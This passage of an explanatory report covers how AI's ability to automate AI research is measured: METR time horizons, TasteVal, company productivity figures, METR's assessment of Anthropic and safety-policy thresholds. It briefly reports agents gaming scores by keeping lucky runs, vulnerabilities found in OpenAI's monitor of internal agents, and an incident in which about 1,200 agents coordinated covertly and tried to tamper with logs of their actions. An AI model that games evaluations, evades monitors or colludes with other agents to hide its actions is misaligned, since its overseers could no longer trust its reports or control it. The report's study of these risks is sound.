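Ho and Whitfill think historical statistics have little more to offer and the field needs experiments. They suggest testing how much software progress comes from better data, and randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets to see how many useful ideas each group finds. They also want to know whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The answer would help show whether σ is near 2.58 or near zero, but a full-scale test takes as much compute as training a leading model, and very few organisations have that much.

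## Testing how well AI systems do research

Outsiders who lack the companies' own figures can still test AI systems by giving them research tasks and comparing the results with people's work. The scores can show whether the systems have the skills that automated research needs and how fast those skills are improving, but not whether such research would keep accelerating.

### Calculating a time horizon

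It is hard to tell from a benchmark score of 60 percent what a system could do at work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR therefore proposed the time horizon, which expresses a system's ability as a length of task.

METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. These people have on average about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, the fields that most of the tasks come from. Some tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.

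An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating and fit a curve to the successes and failures. The curve has the form

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50 percent whatever the value of *b*, so *h* is the time horizon. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. If *b* is 1, a system with an 8-hour horizon at 50 percent has a horizon of 2 hours at 80 percent and only about 5 minutes at 99 percent.

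METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings. An 8-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. It doesn't mean that an agent could replace an employee for a day, because the people METR timed were new to the projects, like new hires, and experienced staff would have finished sooner.

A 50 percent success rate on tasks of a given length is an average, so a model may reliably complete some of those tasks and consistently fail others. METR originally put GPT-5's 50 percent time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

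### The trend, and a task set that became too easy

In METR's original data, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the test set from 170 tasks to 228. On the new set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The old set gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so the choice of tasks accounts for part of the speed-up. The new tasks also raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55 percent.

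| AI system | Released | Time horizon at 50% success | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

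The rapid rise surprised even METR's staff. In January, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

The confidence intervals widened because METR was running out of tasks that the best systems failed. When a system completes nearly every task, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is among the longest in the set or beyond them. The set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, equivalent to 11 to 16 months of progress at the recent doubling times. On May 8, when it added Mythos Preview, METR announced that measurements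 above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's results on a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working month about seven months after GPT-6 Astra and a working year about 20 months after it.

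The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But if METR's timed workers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would not affect the doubling time, because it multiplies all the horizons equally, but it matters a great deal for judging whether AI has reached a particular level.

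A steady doubling time also doesn't mean steady progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises evenly with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. It finds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

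### Research with a fixed score

Other tests come closer to the daily work of AI research. In CORE-Bench, a system receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun the analysis and confirm the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later, meaning they scored about as high as its flaws allow. Researchers need to be able to reproduce results, but doing so doesn't require discovering anything new.

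Anthropic asks each new Claude model to take a program that trains a small AI model and make the program run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Claude can rewrite the code, time it and try again any number of times. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

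Within a year, Claude's results on this test went from slightly worse than a skilled person's day of work to far better, with improvement measured by how fast the code ran. The 52-fold figure doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times as fast. Anthropic says the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and recommends the comparison between models as the more informative result. The human figure is for a single working day, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a month.

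### The weak-to-strong project

The most ambitious test of this kind comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the project studied a small-scale version of that problem. A model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) labeled examples for one with four billion. The stronger model had to learn from these labels, many of them wrong, which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Claude-based agents working on this problem closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two people closed 23 percent.

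The share of the gap that a method recovers is

(strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy).

Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would reach 80 percent if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70 percent has recovered half the gap.

Two members of the research team spent a week adjusting four known methods. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum. With the example's figures, the two people would have raised the strong model's accuracy to 64.6 percent, and the agents would have raised it to 79.4 percent.

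The comparison favours the agents in some ways. They worked for far longer in total and were free to devise new methods, while the people only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping the ones that happened to score well. In a version of the task with mathematics problems, the agents found that the most common answer was usually correct, which let them score well without solving the research problem.

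Besides choosing the problem, Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and scored lower.

The agents' methods did not reliably carry over to other settings. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, although its coding result was only double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 75 percent of the gap in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly and think a better adaptation might work.

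A later project had more success at full scale. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 looked for ways to correct bad behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that within 60 hours the agents closed 65 percent of the model's safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version it released. Their solution used only about 2,000 training examples and relied on known ideas. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98 percent of the methods the agents proposed used a single published technique.

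### Choosing the next step

In all these projects, the agents had a score to improve. Researchers often have to decide what to do without one, and the main dispute about research taste is whether AI can do this as well as they can.

Anthropic tested this kind of judgement using records from January to March 2026 of its own researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

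Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview beat it 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Both models faced the same moments, so their scores can be compared. The test included only moments when Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so the 64 percent is not evidence that Claude has better judgement than they do.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and there the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. The two results allow a rough calculation of how the models would do overall. If researchers choose badly at a share *q* of all moments, a model like Mythos Preview would win

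0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of the comparisons. This passes one half only if *q* is above 68 percent. Unless Anthropic's researchers go wrong at more than two-thirds of their decisions, following them is still better than following the model. The model could be a useful adviser all the same, if researchers could tell when they were going wrong.

Another limitation is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge could only predict how they would have worked out. The judge might also have the same preferences as the models it was judging.

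### TasteVal

TasteVal, published in October 2026, avoids this problem by running the experiments. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn wrote eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. The person or model under test designs experiments and interprets the results but writes no code. A separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, carries out the experiments on a single chip. Each attempt can use the chip for up to 40 hours.

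Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's "compute multiplier" is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, and the experts cost $9,123. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the results differ greatly between them. (Opus 5.5 refused to do one, so its own figure comes from seven.)

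The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled about every 15 months without accelerating. Models' speed at reaching an expert's result has therefore improved rapidly, and their ability to surpass it more slowly. The multiplier matters more if a shortage of chips is holding research back, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling the speed of the chips. The quality of the final results matters more if progress depends on results that nobody could get before.

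The models won without original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either. They mostly combined known methods and sometimes modified one. The lack of invention may therefore reflect the limits of working for 40 hours on one chip, so it is poor evidence that models can't invent.

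The strongest experts still had a better way of telling real improvements from chance. They began by measuring how much the result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a chance result for a real improvement.

Participants in the main experiment could see a score for each attempt, whereas researchers often have to devise their own measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never attempted the tasks without scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with them under the same conditions.

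The choice of problem, which TasteVal doesn't test, is harder to score. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models had improved. Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

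Tests of research judgment are limited by how often experts agree. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether an AI system can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It includes only pairs on which experienced researchers tended to agree, yet Anthropic estimates that another researcher would match its answers just 77 percent of the time. Guessing would match 50 percent, so an expert would score only 27 percentage points above chance.

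### The gap between tests and real work

High benchmark scores can overstate how useful a system is, most clearly in software engineering. SWE-bench gives a model a real project's code and a bug report, and a solution passes if the repaired program passes the project's own tests. In two years, models went from scores in the low single digits to saturating the benchmark. But maintainers of such projects would refuse to merge many of the passing solutions. They also need code that other people can understand and extend, which automatic tests don't check. METR similarly found that agents perform substantially worse when graders assess the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

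Tests also leave out much of what makes a job difficult. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, while an employee has to remember past conversations, work with colleagues and guess what a vague request means. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can complete in hours or days. This fits the very short time horizons that OpenAI and Google have measured on their own work.

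By one measure, the gap is closing quickly. Anthropic tracks how often Claude completes its staff's coding requests without needing correction. On the most open-ended requests, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. An engineer would normally have taken two or three days. These figures come from real work, but Claude judges which sessions succeeded, and staff may choose requests they expect it to handle.

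### Where on the scale is the threshold?

A saturated test can't locate a threshold that lies beyond its hardest task. Suppose AI could take over a laboratory's research once it could reliably complete month-long projects. Scores on a test made up of day-long tasks would rise until systems could do a day's work, then stay close to 100 percent as systems progressed to month-long projects and crossed the threshold. SWE-bench and CORE-Bench are now saturated, and METR's old task set was nearly saturated by May.

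Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks on which the best possible score is far above an expert's, so TasteVal should distinguish between models for some time. But nobody knows which compute multiplier or time horizon would be enough to automate AI research. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Even if these are right, a laboratory might need systems that can handle years of work, or it might manage by dividing its research into week-long projects.

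A forecasting model can connect a score to a threshold, but this requires more assumptions. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, which estimates the chance of a "taste-only singularity", where improvements in research taste are enough to keep progress accelerating. The estimate rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

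They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale research at AI companies as it does on eight tasks that each need one chip and give quick, clear scores. Their test with hidden scores weakly supports this assumption. Hiding the scores roughly halved the multipliers of both an older and a newer model, which would lower the level of taste but not its growth rate.

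## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI development

An AI's high score on a research task doesn't show how much it speeds up a whole company's research. Benchmarks don't cover most of a company's work, and its staff share a limited number of chips. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures about their own research, and in November METR published an assessment that drew on Anthropic's internal data. The multipliers cited range from about 1.4 to 8, mostly because they measure different things.

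### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The simplest measure to report is the share of work that AI does, such as the proportion of code it writes. Companies also report output per person, such as lines of code per engineer. Experiments usually measure how much faster people finish a particular task with AI. None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up overall progress, meaning how much sooner a company develops a model of a given ability, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

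Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The team spends 40 days writing code, 20 deciding what to test and interpreting the results, and 40 waiting for experiments to finish because it has a limited number of chips. Then AI starts writing 90 percent of the code, and coding becomes ten times as fast. Coding now takes 4 days and the whole project takes 64, so the project is 1.56 times as fast. If coding took no time, the project would take 60 days, which is 1.67 times as fast as before.

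Now suppose the team responds to faster coding by writing seven times as much code, and the extra code adds nothing to the result. Coding then takes 28 days and the whole project takes 88.

| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90% |
| Speed-up of coding | 10 times |
| Code written per person per day | 8 times as much |
| Speed-up of the project | 1.14 times |

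AI can also have a large effect while doing a small share of the work. If it wrote no code but its advice let the team get the same result from half the experiments, the project would take 80 days instead of 100, making it 1.25 times as fast.

Even "overall progress is twice as fast" can refer to either uplift or acceleration. Uplift is the ratio of a company's present pace to the pace it would manage today without AI, while acceleration is the ratio of its present pace to its past pace. If taking AI away would halve the company's pace, its uplift is 2. But if new ideas have meanwhile become twice as hard to find, and nothing else has changed, the company is moving no faster than before. Naam could therefore be right that progress had not accelerated by September, even if AI was already helping researchers a great deal.

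### Anthropic's figures

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The newer figure is probably a little low, because the company's attribution system misses some of Claude's code, and the code not credited to Claude includes files that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have said 90 percent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

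In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Part of the reason is that staff now do work they would otherwise never have started. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but probably nobody would have spent that long on it. People also have to review what Claude writes, and Anthropic says this has become a new bottleneck.

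In August, AI did 26 percent of R&D work with at most high-level supervision. This is consistent with the 80 percent figure, which includes code that Claude wrote while an engineer directed it closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such extrapolations are likely to mislead as AI's share of the work approaches 100 percent, because people hand over the easiest work first.

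Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and appeared days after the company had filed to go public. Anthropic therefore had a reason to look productive, although it also volunteered most of the caveats.

### OpenAI's figures and the "research intern"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

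An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday equals 24.8 agent-hours, spread across agents that often run at the same time. The figure measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to it as one that succeeds in the same time, and a model that did the same work in half the time would lower it.

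OpenAI's other data measure research more directly. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so OpenAI can't credit the whole increase to AI. Agents have become good at repairing OpenAI's internal research software. Attendance fell at several of the sessions where specialists helped colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning still made up a very small fraction of what agents wrote.

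Agents also often needed human help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of tasks that researchers gave to agents. Over six months, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours.

OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition fits the intervention data because it allows for human direction. It also sets no success rate, so a system could meet it and still have the 80 percent time horizon of about 12 minutes that OpenAI measured on its own work. The milestone is based on the kind of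 task AI can do and doesn't measure how much faster OpenAI's research goes.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips were scarce. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments ready to run, and faster coding helps least when experiments are already waiting for chips.

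### Did Claude make researchers four times as productive?

The most disputed number is the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported. It is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams, who compared their output when using Mythos Preview to what they would have produced on the same projects without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

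People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR (2025) found that software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it was making them faster. Today's models are far better, so the trial is weak evidence about current uplift, but it is a reason to distrust impressions. Such trials have become difficult to repeat. METR (2026) ran into selection problems because developers who depend on AI don't want to do tasks without it. Timing a single task is also less informative when a developer runs several agents at once.

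METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

METR (2026) asked technical workers separately how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. They reported a median speed gain of 3 times and value gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise much more than value when AI speeds up tasks that were barely worth doing. Respondents put the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

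Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the Anthropic figure would mean. On a straightforward reading, AI would be as valuable to the company as having each technical employee do four hours of work in every hour, without tiring and without AI. The speedup would have to apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research calls this a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" and considers it very unlikely. If it were true, the author would expect powerful AI radically sooner.

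How much sooner depends on how much computing power limits research. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that overall R&D would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. If overall speed is researcher productivity raised to a fixed power, this guess implies that the power is about 0.55. Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute makes up two-thirds of research costs suggests one-third.

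| Productivity of researchers | Overall speed, from METR's guess | Overall speed, if compute counts for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 8 times | 3.2 times | 2 times |

Anthropic said in its report on Mythos that the model's effect on overall R&D was "well short of" 2 times. Under METR's guess about how much compute matters, this contradicts a true fourfold gain for researchers, but the two are compatible if compute counts for two-thirds. Part of the dispute over the poll is therefore about how much compute matters, and asking staff how productive they feel can't settle that.

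In its note, METR also considers it plausible that the eightfold rise in code reflects a productivity gain of more than 2 times for researchers, but lists several ways the true gain could be smaller. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. Researchers may be producing large amounts of low-stakes code that is worth 5 to 20 percent as much as the code they wrote before. Or they may be writing some code because they enjoy working this way, even though it does nothing for their research.

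### Looking for a bend in a capability index

Another approach is to measure whether models are improving faster, rather than what staff do. This requires a single scale for models that took different tests years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version of it, AECI, use item response theory, a method from educational testing, to build one. This method estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, so a model can get a score without taking all the tests.

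According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Analysts plot the scores against time, fit two straight lines that meet at a break, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. If the index rose by 10 points a year before the break and 19 after it, the slope ratio is 1.9.

A single large jump can produce a ratio like this without any lasting change of pace. Suppose an index rises by 1 point a month, then one unusually large model adds 5 points at once before the index returns to its earlier pace. The index gains 17 points that year instead of 12, so a line from start to finish is 1.4 times as steep as before. Some people thought Mythos Preview was a jump of this kind. Mowshowitz writes that this was reasonable based on Anthropic's public models, but not once the unreleased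 ones are included. Adding the most recent internal models raised the ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Whether acceleration appears also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have trained models hardest. For the fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the data best. That test allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

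A bend in the line also isn't enough to identify its cause. More chips, better training data or a new method invented by people would bend the line in the same way as AI doing research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Finding out how much of the acceleration came from AI required access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, drew on that data. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work, but the company gave it free use of AI models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

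Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. The equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks, ending in late October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They had scores for unreleased models, but they did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

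METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Slope ratio of AECI for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Same ratio under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
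| Same ratio with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's older models may be too low, in which case part of the rise since then is not real. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Another problem is that Anthropic's models are close to saturating many of the benchmarks.

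METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. At a ratio of 1.9, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives an acceleration from AI alone of 1.72, matching the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated. With METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3, the same share gives 1.24 and 2.6. METR calls the 80 percent substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It is more confident that training compute does not explain the speed-up, because compute had not been growing faster than before.

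This result makes the poll's fourfold figure seem more plausible than it did in the spring. Under METR's July guess about compute's share of progress, a 1.7-fold gain from AI would require researchers to be about 2.7 times as productive. If compute's share is two-thirds, they would need to be about 5 times as productive. The comparison is rough because AI can also speed up research by choosing better experiments, which saves compute as well as labour.

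METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of the company's model training, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of the bottlenecks, and details of forecasts for future models. METR adds that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The public case is therefore mainly a slope on a graph, while METR's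 confidence is partly based on evidence it couldn't publish.

METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic during the project and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

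There is some reason to trust METR's judgement anyway, because it differs from what its staff had expected. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Both had been more sceptical than Anthropic.

Anthropic's own estimate was also close to 2, although its public statement made it sound lower. In August the company said publicly that AI's speed-up was significant but had not reached a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The exact number matters because Anthropic's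 safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes the company has already crossed it.

### Fourteen indicators

Months before these disclosures, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 indicators that companies and outsiders should track. They cover the extent of automation, the pace of progress, and whether people can still oversee the research. The last column below compares these indicators with what had become public by late 2026.

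| Indicator | What it could show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tests | Potential for automation | Many results |
| Scores of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Some comparisons of AI with people |
| Tests of whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Ability to oversee | Findings from one exercise at OpenAI |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Need for oversight | Results for many new models |
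| Yearly fall in compute needed for a given score | Pace of progress | Outside estimates |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Usefulness across tasks and teams | Anthropic's polls |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Automation of direction-setting | General statements |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work people still do | OpenAI's breakdown of agents' work, not people's |
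| Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | Whether review is keeping up | A few related figures |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Need for oversight | Individual incidents |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Replacement of people | Outside estimates |
| Division of compute between activities | Growth of the AI workforce | Partial data from OpenAI |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Replacement of labour by machines | Outside estimates |
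| Actions AI may take without approval | Autonomy in practice | Not among the metrics companies report |

The OpenAI exercise lasted three weeks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected real use, but METR has not verified this.

Companies tend to publish most readily the figures that are easiest to count. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists contributor productivity and measures of AI use among the figures that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported. OpenAI also reports how many experiments its researchers run and how often agents succeed, while Anthropic has reported on resources and on people's ability to intervene in what agents do. Neither company has said what value of any of these metrics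 would lead it to limit automation.

Chan and colleagues argue that the indicators work best in combination. A rising compute share could mean that AI is replacing researchers or that the company is doing larger training runs. Data on how the company uses its compute would help distinguish these explanations, because automation should shift more of it to running AI agents inside the company. A fall in the number of researchers would suggest automation, but AI could also lead a company to hire more researchers by making each one more valuable.

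They consider the compute share fairly easy to calculate, while tracking defects takes the most effort, since a company has to label AI-made work and follow it for months. Some of the figures would help competitors or expose details about individual staff, so they suggest reporting those to governments confidentially and perhaps publishing only industry totals. OpenAI has gone further, saying the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

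## Thresholds in company safety policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that names levels of AI capability and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches them. All three include levels for the ability to do AI research, because a system that speeds up research could be dangerous even if the company never sold it.

Chan and colleagues worry that new dangers would arrive faster than society could prepare for them. AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient. People could also lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice when research goes wrong. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately instead coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried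 to tamper with the records of their actions. Finally, a company or country that pulled far ahead could escape the checks that rivals, courts and legislatures now place on it.

### Levels based on jobs and levels based on speed

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how the researchers worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it can do AI R&D without people. OpenAI accepts as a sign of this either an AI research scientist that outperforms humans or a new generation of models developed in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, at a pace that lasts for several months.

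Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy also used a job to define its lower threshold for AI R&D, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration in the pace of AI development. The company now relies on pace. In a filing quoted in *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it describes the threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" and treats a doubling as dramatic.

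The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has an "acceleration" level and an "automation" level. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, for example by doubling its pace. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at about the same cost.

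| Level | Yardstick | What a model must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Job | Help every researcher as much as an extra research engineer would |
| OpenAI, Critical | Job or speed | Outperform human research scientists, or make progress five times as fast for several months |
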